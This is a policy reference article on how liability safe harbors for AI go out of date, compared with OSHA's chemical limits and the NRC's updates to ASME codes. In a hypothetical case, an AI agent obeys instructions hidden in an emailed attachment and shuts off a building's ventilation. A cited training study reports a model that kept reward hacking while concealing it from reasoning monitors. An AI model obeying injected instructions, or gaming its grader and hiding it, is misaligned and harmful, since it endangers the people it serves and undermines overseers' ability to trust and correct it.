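# Sunset clauses and self-updating standards in liability shields for AI

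## How a liability shield works and how it goes out of date

A liability shield is a rule that removes or reduces legal liability for those who meet stated conditions. Legislatures use shields to keep useful industries in business and to reward safety work that the law does not otherwise require. Many shields are safe harbors, which protect companies that follow a specified practice or standard. In the United States, the standard often comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary frameworks for managing cybersecurity and AI risks. Ohio, for example, gives companies a defense in data-breach suits if their security programs follow a recognized framework, and Texas gives AI companies a defense if they follow NIST's AI framework.

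Safe harbors of this kind can become outdated because engineers keep learning after a legislature picks a standard. When they find that a practice in the standard is inadequate, the law may continue to protect the companies that follow it. How long this protection lasts depends on a few drafting choices, most of which lawmakers tried in other fields well before AI.

### One lawsuit under four rules

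A hypothetical company, Larkfield, sells an AI agent that runs the boilers and ventilation in apartment buildings and reads each building's email. In 2026 a stranger emails one building an attachment with hidden instructions. The agent follows them and shuts off the ventilation, and carbon monoxide puts a tenant, Ana Ortiz, in hospital.

Before selling the agent, Larkfield had tested it against the 2023 edition of a published safety standard. That edition required tests of commands typed by users, but not of commands hidden in documents. By the time of the accident, other engineers had published a cheap test for hidden commands, but Larkfield had not run it.

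Without a shield, Ortiz sues for negligence and has to prove that Larkfield failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. Larkfield presents evidence that it complied with the 2023 edition, Ortiz presents evidence of the newer test and its cost, and the jury weighs both. Following an industry's custom is evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive proof.

The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals decision about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather warnings. The court held the owner liable even though tug owners commonly went without receivers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes the reasoning as a comparison between the low cost of a receiver and the value of the cargo lost without one. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*,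 the American Law Institute's summary of the common law of injuries, has the same rule for custom and a parallel one for legislation. Obeying a statute or regulation is evidence of care, but a jury may still find negligence.

Courts treat voluntary standards in much the same way. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's review of how US law uses AI governance standards, quotes a 2012 federal ruling that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive", are admissible. It also lists punitive damages cases in which complying with an industry standard did not establish a manufacturer's good faith, and what the manufacturer knew counted for more. One manufacturer had resisted safer designs to save money, and another knew of a remaining risk but neither warned of it nor fixed it.

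Now suppose the state has enacted a rebuttable presumption. If Larkfield proves that it met the 2023 edition, the court assumes that it acted properly unless Ortiz proves otherwise. This may change less than it seems, since a negligence plaintiff carries the burden of proof anyway. The presumption matters most if the statute demands unusually strong evidence to overcome it or restricts what that evidence may be. If Ortiz may use any evidence of carelessness, the newer test becomes relevant again.

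Even a weak presumption can hurt a plaintiff who has little evidence, as is often the case for AI plaintiffs. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration observed in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) that people harmed by AI systems can struggle to prove, or even recognize, that an AI system led to the harm. HB 2157, a Washington State bill that Fryc describes, would give a rebuttable presumption to deployers (companies that put AI systems to use) whose risk management conforms to NIST's framework, the international standard ISO 42001 or something similarly rigorous.

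With an affirmative defense, by contrast, Larkfield has to raise the defense and prove every element, which means opening its test records to the court. If it succeeds, Ortiz loses, even if every juror thinks the 2023 edition was out of date. Her lawyers can only dispute that Larkfield complied, for example by arguing that it skipped a required test or ran it on an earlier version of the agent.

Immunity bars all liability for the acts it covers. Larkfield asks the judge to dismiss the suit at the start, and the two sides argue over whether the statute covers running a building's ventilation. The court doesn't examine how careful Larkfield was unless the legislature made care, or compliance with some standard, a condition of the immunity.

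| Rule | What Larkfield must prove | What Ortiz can still argue | Effect of the newer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Nothing, though compliance helps | That Larkfield was careless | The jury weighs it |
| Rebuttable presumption | That it met the standard | That Larkfield was careless all the same | It can defeat the presumption, unless the statute limits rebuttal |
| Affirmative defense | That it met the standard | That Larkfield did not in fact comply | None, if the standard omits it |
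| Immunity | That the statute covers its conduct | That the conduct falls outside the statute | None |

### A fixed test in place of an open one

The ordinary negligence rule updates itself. The hidden-command test can count against Larkfield without any amendment to the rule, because an expert witness can describe it to the jury. But Larkfield learns what reasonable care required only at the verdict, years after it made its decisions and from jurors who already know the outcome.

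A safe harbor replaces that open question with a fixed one that a company can answer in advance. This benefits the public as well as the company, because a company that knows which practices will protect it has a reason to pay for them. Kierans and colleagues make this argument for AI by analogy with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the US nuclear industry's liability for accidents. They think a similar bargain could lead AI developers to document their safety work rigorously.

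The same paper also cites some evidence against fixed tests. Research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster found a "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance. A shield could encourage that habit. Once Larkfield qualifies for its defense, spending money to look for flaws outside the standard gives it no further legal protection, though it may still protect the firm's customers and reputation. When NTIA asked for public comments on AI accountability, only a small minority addressed safe harbors, and some of those doubted that AI companies should have them for harms their systems cause. One commenter warned of "liability-washing", meaning audits that a company commissions to escape liability.

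Drafters can try to keep the legal test current by wording it loosely. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from product liability suits if, among other conditions, they test and audit their systems "consistent with industry best practices", a phrase Fryc quotes. Under that wording, Ortiz could argue that best practice by 2026 included the hidden-command test. But the court would then again have to decide what a good company would have done, and Larkfield would lose much of the certainty that the shield was supposed to provide. Precise wording is more certain but goes out of date, and it can even penalize a company for improving. If Larkfield replaces an old test with a better one, it may no longer comply with the edition that the statute names.

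### The clauses that decide how a shield ages

Most shields tied to a standard rely on incorporation by reference, in which a law or rule gives an outside document legal force by naming it instead of copying it out.

- A static reference names one dated edition of a standard, so later editions do not count until someone changes the law.
- A dynamic reference points to whatever edition is current, so the legal test changes when the standard does.
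- A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a set date or event unless the legislature renews it.
- A grace period is the time a company has to move to a new edition before it loses protection.
- A savings clause keeps protection for conduct that took place before a law expired or changed.
- The default on inaction is what happens to the shield or the standard if the legislature, regulator or standards body does nothing.

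These clauses could decide Larkfield's case. Suppose the standards body published a new edition in 2025 that included the hidden-command test. Larkfield would keep its defense under a static reference to the 2023 edition, but under a dynamic reference it would keep it only if the accident fell within the grace period. If instead the whole shield had expired after the accident but a month before Ortiz sued, a savings clause would still protect Larkfield.

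The default on inaction gets less attention than the others, perhaps because statutes often don't state it. When a statute has a static reference and no sunset clause, the default is that companies that follow the old edition of the standard stay protected indefinitely.

### Update lag

Together, these choices determine the update lag, which is the time from when engineers know of a better practice until the law stops protecting the old one. It can be expressed as a simple sum. Courts and statutes do not use this measure, which is original to this reference.

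*Update lag = time for the standards body to revise + time for the law to adopt the revision + grace period*

Suppose engineers publish the hidden-command test in January 2026. The standards body takes three years to issue an edition that requires it, the legislature takes two more to name that edition in the statute, and the statute gives companies one year to comply. The lag is six years, so Larkfield can skip the test and keep its defense until January 2032, however many accidents happen in the meantime.

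A dynamic reference brings the lag down to four years by removing the wait for the law to adopt a new edition of the standard. With a static reference and no deadline, that wait has no upper limit. Abolishing the grace period saves one year, but companies would then lose protection on the day a new edition appears, before they have had time to adapt. If a sunset clause ends the shield in 2030, protection for the old practice ends then, whatever the standards body has done. But a legislature can renew a shield without updating the standard inside it, and then the lag keeps growing.

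The sum is a simplification because the waits can overlap, for instance when a legislature starts work from a draft edition. It also requires an agreed date on which the better practice became known, and in AI there may not be one.

### How fast AI safety practice changes

A six-year lag might do little harm in a field where good practice changes once in a generation. The best public record of how fast it changes in AI is the safety frameworks that leading developers write for themselves. Each framework describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it promises when a model has them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

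Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps a dated changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Version | Date | Days since the last version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 392 | New capability thresholds; less prescriptive testing and safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 167 | Thresholds for weapons development and AI research |
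| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 44 | Narrower scope for one security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 37 | Mostly clarifications |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 | More power over external review for an oversight trust |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 27 | New threshold for chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 43 | New threshold for automated AI research; changes to risk reports |

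Anthropic revised its policy eight times in 1,023 days, about once every four months, and five of those revisions came in 2026. Its policy page still listed version 3.4 as the latest in December 2026. At that pace, Anthropic would revise its policy about seventeen times during a six-year update lag.

Current version numbers give a rough idea of how often the other large developers revise their frameworks. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) cites version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and version 2.1 of Meta's framework (October 2026), which Meta has also renamed. OpenAI's version has been in place for more than a year and a half, so Anthropic's pace is not typical of the whole industry.

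Counting versions also overstates how much practice changes. Anthropic made version 2.2 by amending a footnote, and described version 3.1 as mostly clarification. If only the two large overhauls count, versions 2.0 and 3.0, the interval is 13 to 16 months, and a six-year lag would still span four or five such intervals.

Revisions do not always improve safety. In version 2.0 of its framework, Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing. In version 2.2, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand. There were arguments for both changes. But if a shield included a dynamic reference to a company's own framework, the company could loosen the legal test by loosening the framework.

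The first version of Anthropic's policy shows how quickly a written test can go out of date. In a review published with version 2.0, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for measuring model autonomy with an evaluation they thought was stronger, although one reading of the policy required an amendment first. It had also finished a round of evaluations three days late, and said the delay had improved their quality. If a legal defense had depended on following version 1.0 to the letter, either departure could have put it at risk. Anthropic then moved away from fixed lists. It explained in its changelog that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve them in advance, and later called specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

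Public bodies can sometimes keep up. Singhal records that a Chinese national standards committee released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025 and replaced it with version 3.0 a year later. A revision therefore need not take three years, as in the Larkfield example, although general guidance is presumably easier to revise than a detailed test procedure.

Sometimes the right test does not exist yet. Cheng (2026) noted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because researchers had not yet built the benchmark that measures it.

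In other cases, a practice that looks sensible turns out to do harm. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task properly. An obvious remedy is to penalize the model during training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, and a standards committee might well have written that into a checklist.

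Google's own measurements count against that remedy. Cheng quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in which the company analyzed a training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but the model still took shortcuts, and the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Solution features associated with reward hacking increased by 26% over the same training. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

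This was one small run and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. Google also did a similar run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. That model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the first model to stop mentioning them. A company that followed the imagined checklist could have ended up with cleaner-looking records and a model that was harder to monitor, and under an affirmative defense it would have used those records to prove compliance.

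It is unclear when the update lag for that practice would begin. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that developers' ability to monitor written reasoning might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their development decisions affect it. Google published its measurements fifteen months later. With a six-year lag, a shield would keep protecting the penalty until July 2031 if the lag starts with the warning, or until October 2032 if it starts with the measurements.

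## Workplace chemical limits that were adopted once and stayed

U.S. limits on chemicals in workplace air show how long an update lag can last. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, still applies several hundred limits that it copied from other bodies' standards in 1971. These limits are regulatory duties, not a liability shield, so OSHA can fine an employer who exceeds one, and an employer who meets them all can still be sued. But Congress faced the same drafting problem as a legislature writing a safe harbor. It wanted to borrow an outside standard quickly and then keep it current, but it achieved only the quick adoption.

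### A shortcut that lasted two years

Section 6(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave the Secretary of Labor two years to turn existing federal standards and national consensus standards into binding rules without a hearing or public comment. The Secretary had to adopt each standard unless he found that it would not improve safety or health.

OSHA used this power within months. According to its *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), it took about 400 limits from federal rules for government contractors. Those rules came from the 1968 list of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private scientific association. OSHA took about 25 more limits from the American Standards Association. Each limit caps the amount of one substance in the air, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift and often expressed in parts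 per million (ppm).

The shortcut worked because industry already knew these limits and nobody had to argue over the evidence for each one. The Senate committee conceded that the borrowed standards "may not be as effective or up to date as is desirable", but it wanted a national minimum in place at once. The committee also considered it "essential" that OSHA keep improving and replacing the standards.

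The two years ran out in 1973, and Congress provided no similar shortcut for updates. Since then, OSHA has had to use section 6(b) for almost any change, which means publishing a proposal, taking comments and holding a hearing if anyone asks for one. It must also show that each limit is feasible, meaning that industry can find the technology and survive the cost.

In 1980, the Supreme Court made the limits still harder to replace. It struck down OSHA's attempt to cut the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm because the agency had not first shown that workers faced a significant risk at 10 ppm. OSHA must now show this for every replacement, although the 1971 limits were adopted without such a test. The justices suggested, as an illustration, that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could count as significant, and OSHA has used that figure as a benchmark ever since.

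OSHA completed only 13 rules in 19 years by this route, covering 26 substances, according to *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard* (Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport, 1991). ACGIH, a private body, revised its list of exposure limits every year. By 1987, its limits were lower than OSHA's for 234 substances, and its list included another 168 that OSHA did not regulate.

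### 428 substances at once

In 1989 OSHA tried to update its outdated chemical limits with a single rule. It started from ACGIH's 1987–88 list and considered 428 substances. According to OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993), the final rule lowered 212 limits, set 164 new ones, left 51 unchanged and raised one, for carbon dioxide.

For most substances, OSHA checked whether studies had found harm at concentrations the old limit allowed, but did not calculate how many workers would fall ill at that limit. If studies had found harm, OSHA declared the risk significant and chose a lower limit, sometimes with a safety margin below the levels where studies had found effects. To estimate costs, it surveyed 5,700 firms and visited 90. It concluded that the rule would cost industry $788 million a year and prevent 683 deaths a year, or about $1.2 million per death prevented, leaving aside any other benefit.

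Industry and labor broadly supported the update, but 25 lawsuits followed, 15 of which settled. In the remaining ten, industry groups challenged seven limits as unproven, and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, challenged 16 as too weak. In July 1992 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the whole rule, including 405 limits that none of these suits had specifically challenged.

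The judges decided the case on the evidence for each limit. In their opinion, which Justia publishes as *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations*, they said every limit had to "stand independently", with its own finding of significant risk and proof of feasibility. OSHA's limit for bismuth telluride, for example, seemed to rest on one study in which animals showed almost no effects at several times that concentration. The judges did not object to a rule that covered many substances, or to OSHA's use of the private list to choose them.

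OSHA also had to show feasibility industry by industry, but it had mostly analyzed much broader sectors. For the dry-cleaning solvent perchloroethylene, it compared dry cleaners' costs with the profits of all personal services, a sector that includes funeral homes, barber shops and photography studios. The industry said the true impact on dry cleaners was more than ten times OSHA's estimate. OSHA had not studied industrial degreasing, the solvent's other major use.

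The court accepted that a combined rule might have been "the only practical way" to make a badly needed revision. But OSHA's start-up power had expired, and the judges told the agency it would need "authorization from Congress" to take such a shortcut again. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning "was not incorrect" but that the outcome was extreme. She wanted the unchallenged limits to stay in force while OSHA reworked the others.

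### Back to the limits of 1971

The court refused a rehearing, and the government decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. On March 23, 1993, OSHA's inspectors went back to enforcing the old limits. The 1989 rule had provided that the earlier limits would remain in effect if a court vacated the new ones. OSHA wrote in its notice that many of the old limits were "out of date" and did not protect workers sufficiently. It kept the 1989 limit for grain dust, which was the subject of a settlement. Some states with their own workplace safety programs went on enforcing the 1989 limits.

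The AFL-CIO had argued that the 1989 limit for carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that can cause cancer, was too high, because OSHA itself estimated that it would still lead to 3.7 extra deaths per 1,000 workers over their working lives. The court agreed, since OSHA had offered no reason for stopping there except a lack of time and resources. But the reversal restored the earlier limit, which was about five times as high.

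| Limit for carbon tetrachloride | Milligrams per cubic meter | Parts per million |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA's legal limit, adopted in 1971 | 63 | 10 |
| ACGIH's private list, 1987–88 | 30 | 5 |
| OSHA's 1989 rule, later struck down | 12 | 2 |

If the risk rises in proportion to exposure, a rough assumption, the legal limit allows about 19 extra deaths per 1,000 workers. OSHA published its lower limit in January 1989, so the update lag in its own rules is now almost 38 years. The Environmental Protection Agency issued a much stricter workplace limit for this solvent in 2024 under a different statute, but that did not change OSHA's table.

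OSHA tried again on a smaller scale in 1995. It picked 60 priority substances, narrowed them to 20 and then to seven, and spent several years studying those before giving up without proposing a rule. It explained that fully assessing some of them would have taken substantial resources. It also found that exposure to others had already fallen and companies had voluntarily installed controls. For those chemicals, the outdated limits may have done less harm than the gap between the two lists suggests.

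In 2014 OSHA still had limits for about 470 substances, while ACGIH had values for more than 700 substances and physical agents. At about that time, 95% of OSHA's limits had not changed since 1971, according to *OSHA chemical exposure standards dangerously out of date* in the trade magazine ISHN. OSHA acknowledges on its website that many of its limits are "outdated and inadequate for ensuring protection of worker health" and recommends that employers consider stricter ones.

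Recent federal proposals would leave the 1971 table as it is. In July 2025 OSHA published 25 proposed rules as part of a deregulation program. Fourteen concern chemicals that have their own detailed standards, such as benzene, lead and asbestos, according to AIHA (2026), the professional association of industrial hygienists. These fourteen deal with the choice of respirators, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *OSHA Advisory Committee Raises Concerns Over Agency's Respirator Standard Overhaul* (2026). OSHA (2026) scheduled public hearings on the proposals starting in August.

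California sets its own limits and is updating them, though slowly. In November 2026 a state board proposed cutting the 1988 limit for the solvent trichloroethylene from 25 ppm to 0.24 ppm, as reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026). Using a federal risk assessment from 2011, the board calculated that a full career at 25 ppm would cause 106 cancers per 1,000 workers. California's update lag for this chemical is therefore at least 15 years, even though the 1992 ruling did not bind the state.

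### What compliance with an old limit is worth

Suppose a factory's workers breathe carbon tetrachloride at an average of 8 ppm. This exceeds both the private limit and OSHA's 1989 limit but is below the legal limit, so OSHA cannot cite the employer for exceeding the legal limit.

OSHA's inspectors have one other tool, the general duty clause of the 1970 act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. But under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an employer who complies with a specific standard "shall be deemed to be in compliance" with that clause for the condition the standard covers. In OSHA's enforcement, this rule works much like a safe harbor.

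Complying with a standard does not completely protect an employer. In *UAW v. General Dynamics* (1987), a federal appeals court held that employers can breach the general duty if they know that a standard fails to protect workers from the hazard it covers. OSHA has shown little interest in bringing such cases. When it published tables in 2013 comparing its limits with stricter ones, its head, David Michaels, called the tables "strictly informational and enforcement neutral", as quoted in ISHN's *The truth that sickens and kills*. Michaels also played down the idea that OSHA would often use the general duty clause to enforce the stricter limits.

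Complying with OSHA's limit protects the factory less in a lawsuit. The 1970 act does not alter employers' liability for workplace injuries under other law. The factory's own employees would usually receive workers' compensation, insurance that pays regardless of fault and generally replaces the right to sue the employer. A visiting contractor who fell ill could sue for negligence. The factory's compliance would be evidence of reasonable care, but the jury could reject it. The contractor's lawyers could show the jury that OSHA itself describes its limits as outdated. They could also point to the solvent's safety data sheet, which must list ACGIH's value alongside OSHA's.

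An AI statute with a static reference and an affirmative defense would remove that second check, giving the developer the kind of protection in court that the factory has against OSHA's inspectors.

### Why the old limits lasted

The limits were easier to adopt than to revise. In 1971 OSHA could adopt about 425 limits without defending any of them at a hearing. To replace one, it has to prove that the old limit leaves a significant risk, that the new one reduces it, and that each affected industry can comply. If it fails, or never tries, the old limit stays by default, even though the evidence behind it is older.

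The 1992 ruling made this imbalance worse, but OSHA had already fallen far behind by 1987. In *OSHA Standards-Setting* (2010), John Howard, then director of the federal institute that recommends exposure limits to OSHA, blames much of the slowdown on requirements that Congress, presidents and courts added from 1980 on. These include panels on the effects on small businesses and White House review of costs and benefits. Howard doubts that party politics explains it, because the output of new health standards fell under presidents of both parties. From 2000 through 2008, OSHA adopted only one, on hexavalent chromium, and did so after a court ordered it to.

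OSHA's own habits cause some of the delay. Howard reports the criticism that the agency writes very long, complex standards and cites every published paper on a subject when one good one might be enough. But he also suggests that it does so partly to survive lawsuits, which the 1992 ruling gave it good reason to expect.

### The case against automatic adoption

If Congress had used a dynamic reference, making each new edition of ACGIH's list binding as it appeared, the legal limits would have followed the private ones. The carbon tetrachloride limit would have fallen to 5 ppm by 1987. But there are good reasons to be wary of this approach, even apart from the constitutional limits on adopting future editions, which a Pennsylvania law later ran into.

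ACGIH bases its values on health alone and does not consider whether employers can meet them or what they would cost. It opposes their adoption as legal standards without a separate analysis of those questions. ACGIH explained in the introduction to its 1987 list that some values guard against damage to health and others against irritation or nuisance. Automatic adoption would have forced employers to pay for some limits that nobody had shown to be necessary, and would have given industries such as dry cleaning no chance to contest the cost beforehand.

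The private list could also be too lenient. Robinson and colleagues cite a 1988 review by Castleman and Ziem, which found that 104 of ACGIH's values rested on unpublished claims, often from scientists whose employers had a financial interest in the substance. They also cite a study in which seven of 14 workers developed a skin disease after exposure to a chlorinated compound at a tenth of ACGIH's limit. The federal research institute that Howard later led testified that the 1989 limits, most of them identical to ACGIH's, did not protect workers enough from 98 substances. It had recommended numerical limits for 50 of them, all stricter than the 1989 limits.

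There is also a practical problem, because ACGIH holds the copyright in its list and sells it. Employers and workers would have had to buy a private document to find out what the law required.

These objections apply most strongly to adoption without any review. Congress could instead have reopened the section 6(a) window for each new edition, so that OSHA adopted each new limit unless it found a reason to reject it. The newer limit would then have been the default, and OSHA could have concentrated on disputed cases such as perchloroethylene. But OSHA would have needed enough staff to identify limits that were too weak or based on a company's unverified claims, and in 1989 it did not have time to fully analyze even the carcinogens on its list.

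## Nuclear plant inspection codes updated on a schedule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear power plants, also relies on a private standard, but its requirements have not stayed at the first edition, as OSHA's limits did. The NRC reviews each new edition and adopts it by rule, sometimes with conditions. Each plant must then switch to the latest adopted edition when its own next update is due.

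The standard comes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code has one part on building nuclear components and another on inspecting them in service, for example by checking welds for cracks. A companion code covers testing pumps and valves. Following these codes is a regulatory duty, like meeting OSHA's limits, and is separate from the Price-Anderson liability cap. But the update lag works as it would in a safe harbor, because a plant that follows its adopted edition is in compliance even if ASME has since published a better one.

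The schedule applies only to inspection and testing. For construction, a plant keeps the edition that applied on the date of its construction permit unless its owner chooses a later one. An owner can inspect an old reactor with new methods but can't easily rebuild it to match each new edition.

### From a new edition to a plant's switch

ASME issues a new edition of the boiler code every two years, according to the NRC's *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026). Staff from the NRC and from the companies that own plants help write the code. New editions typically broaden, clarify or delete particular provisions and "do not significantly change code philosophy or approach".

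The NRC then reviews the edition, because its representatives on ASME's committees don't always agree with the result. If the agency has a serious concern about a provision, it adopts the provision with a condition. Some conditions make the code stricter, while others excuse plants from a requirement that research or experience has shown to be needlessly strict. Since 1999, the agency's commissioners have required staff to identify each part of a standard that the staff leave out and justify the omission.

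To adopt a new edition of an inspection code, the NRC publishes a proposal, takes comments and names the edition in 10 CFR 50.55a, the section of its regulations on codes and standards. The provisions then become binding. The NRC has to repeat this process for each edition because of 1 CFR Part 51, the federal rules on incorporation by reference. An agency needs approval from the Director of the Federal Register to incorporate a document, and the approval covers only one edition, not later revisions, so federal agencies have to use static references.

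The NRC could avoid this routine by writing its own inspection manual, but the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies unless doing so would conflict with other law or be impractical. A federal AI regulator would face the same requirement.

The NRC has recently adopted editions of the inspection code about three years after the date they carry. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker based on the agency's published schedules, showed in September that the NRC expected to adopt the 2023 edition in January 2027.

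| ASME editions | NRC adoption | Time since the inspection edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (inspection) and 2020 (testing) | October 2022 | About 3 years |
| 2021 (inspection) and 2022 (testing) | August 2024 | About 3 years |
| 2023 (inspection) | Expected January 2027 | 3 to 4 years |

The cut-off date is 18 months before the plant's update is due. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives the same cut-off for the inspection and testing codes. The plant must use either the latest edition in force on that date or one that the NRC adopts later. The 18 months give the plant time to rewrite its procedures.

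On the update date, the new edition becomes the plant's "code of record", which it must follow until the next update. If a requirement is impractical for the plant's design, the owner can ask for relief from it. The owner can also propose an alternative that is just as safe, or show that complying would cause hardship without a matching gain in safety.

### Why the NRC can update where OSHA could not

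The NRC's Backfit Rule requires it to justify new demands on existing plants, an obstacle comparable to OSHA's burden of proof. But the rule generally does not apply to later editions of the inspection and testing codes. The NRC's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers Code Cases and Update Frequency* (2024) explains that plants already had a duty to update on a schedule, so adopting a new edition implements that duty rather than creating another.

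The NRC decided decades ago that plants must keep up with new editions of the inspection code, so it does not have to reopen that question with each edition. This is probably the most useful feature of the system. Industry can still contest particular provisions during the comment period.

The weak point is the first step, because the NRC has no deadline for adopting new editions. It does so as a matter of policy and long practice. If it stopped, plants would reach their update dates and keep the edition they already had. This is a real danger for standards outside the ASME cycle. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, the NRC planned to adopt the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, an electrical engineering standard, in October 2026, eight years after the edition's date.

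### Code cases between editions

ASME also publishes code cases, which are voluntary alternatives to particular provisions of its codes. Users request them, often because they want to use a newer method before the next edition. One code case sets alternative requirements for plants that upgrade or replace their ultrasonic inspection equipment. The NRC reviews each code case and lists the acceptable ones in regulatory guides, which it incorporates by reference. A separate guide lists the code cases it has not approved.

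The NRC's review can catch problems in ASME's code cases. ASME once limited a code case on welded pipe fittings to pipes with a nominal size of two inches or less, then removed the limit as arbitrary. The NRC restored it as a condition because the limit reflected whether a plant could replace lost coolant fast enough to shut down safely if the fittings failed. In another code case, ASME told engineers evaluating flaws in cast steel pipes to use the metal's toughness at the lowest temperature it reached. The NRC required them to use the most limiting value instead, because this steel can be tougher when cold.

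A plant using a code case for the first time must use the latest approved version, but a plant already using an older version may keep it until its next code update. ASME annuls a code case if the method is no longer needed, has become part of the main code, or has proved inaccurate or inadequate. No new plant may then start using it, but existing users may continue until their next code update. After that, they need the NRC's permission to keep using it.

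The update schedule works like a savings clause with an end date. Plants do not have to revise their programs each time ASME updates its code, but they could also keep using a poor method for longer. The NRC therefore handles safety problems separately, by amending its rules to withdraw approval of a method if experience shows that it is inadequate.

### From ten years to as many as 25

Plants once had to update much more often. In 1976 the NRC required updates every 20 months for testing and every 40 months for inspection. In 1979 it lengthened both periods to ten years, to match the length of a full inspection program under ASME's code.

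In July 2024 the NRC doubled the period again, to two consecutive inspection or testing intervals, for plants that use the 2017 or a later edition. It also approved code cases that let plants lengthen each interval from 10 years to 12. Since ASME's codes allow a one-time extension of one year, a plant can keep the same edition for up to 25 years.

The NRC stated that it did not intend any plant to go more than 25 years between code updates, even if ASME lengthened its intervals further. But this maximum appears only in the explanation published with the rule. The regulation sets the limit at two consecutive intervals, and ASME's code defines the length of an interval. If a future edition had 15-year intervals, the limit would become 30 years unless the NRC adopted that edition with a condition.

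The NRC's main reasons were flexibility and cost. It estimated a net benefit of $45.6 million to $56.2 million, depending on how heavily it discounted future savings. Before discounting, the estimate was $64.5 million, with $55.2 million going to industry and the rest to the NRC. These figures are for the whole rule, including the newly approved code cases. The agency counted savings to plants and itself but did not assign a dollar value to delays in adopting better inspection methods.

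The NRC concluded that the longer period would not make accidents more likely or more severe, because it changed only how often plants updated their programs. This argument is weak, since inspections under a newer edition may find damage that inspections under an older one miss. In the same document, the agency explains that ASME sometimes revises a code case because an inspection method cannot detect a newly discovered form of damage.

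Better evidence came from a comparison the NRC made after several commenters objected to its proposal. The NRC (2023) had proposed to offer the longer period only to plants using at least the 2019 inspection code or the 2020 testing code. It then compared the 2017 and 2019 editions of the inspection code, found no safety-significant differences, and extended the offer to plants using the 2017 editions. But the comparison covered only two years of revisions, and a plant can now skip ten or more editions in a row.

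The NRC received 13 submissions, 10 of them from nuclear industry organizations and trade associations. Most objections concerned limits on the new flexibility, such as the conditions on the 12-year intervals. Two commenters wanted plants to be free to update after a single interval without asking permission, and the NRC agreed. The NRC's summary of the comments includes no argument that two intervals were too long.

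### One plant's dates

Suppose a plant's next inspection interval starts on January 1, 2028. The cut-off was July 1, 2026, when the 2021 edition was the latest the NRC had adopted. The plant must therefore use that edition or a later one. If the NRC adopts the 2023 edition in January 2027 as planned, the owner may use it but does not have to, because the cut-off will have passed.

If the owner stays with the 2021 edition for as long as the rules allow, the results are as follows.

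| | Old rule | New rule, 10-year intervals | New rule, longest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years on the same edition | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Last day | December 31, 2037 | December 31, 2047 | December 31, 2052 |
| Age of the edition on the last day | 16 years | 26 years | 31 years |

Suppose a better way to find cracks first appeared in the 2023 edition. Under the old rule, the plant would have to adopt it in January 2038, an update lag of at least 14 years. Under the new rule, the lag would be at least 24 years, or 29 in the longest case.

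The longer period also affects annulled code cases, because plants already using them may continue until their next code update. If ASME annulled one in 2030 for reasons other than safety, this plant could keep using it until the end of 2037 under the old rule and until the end of 2052 under the new one.

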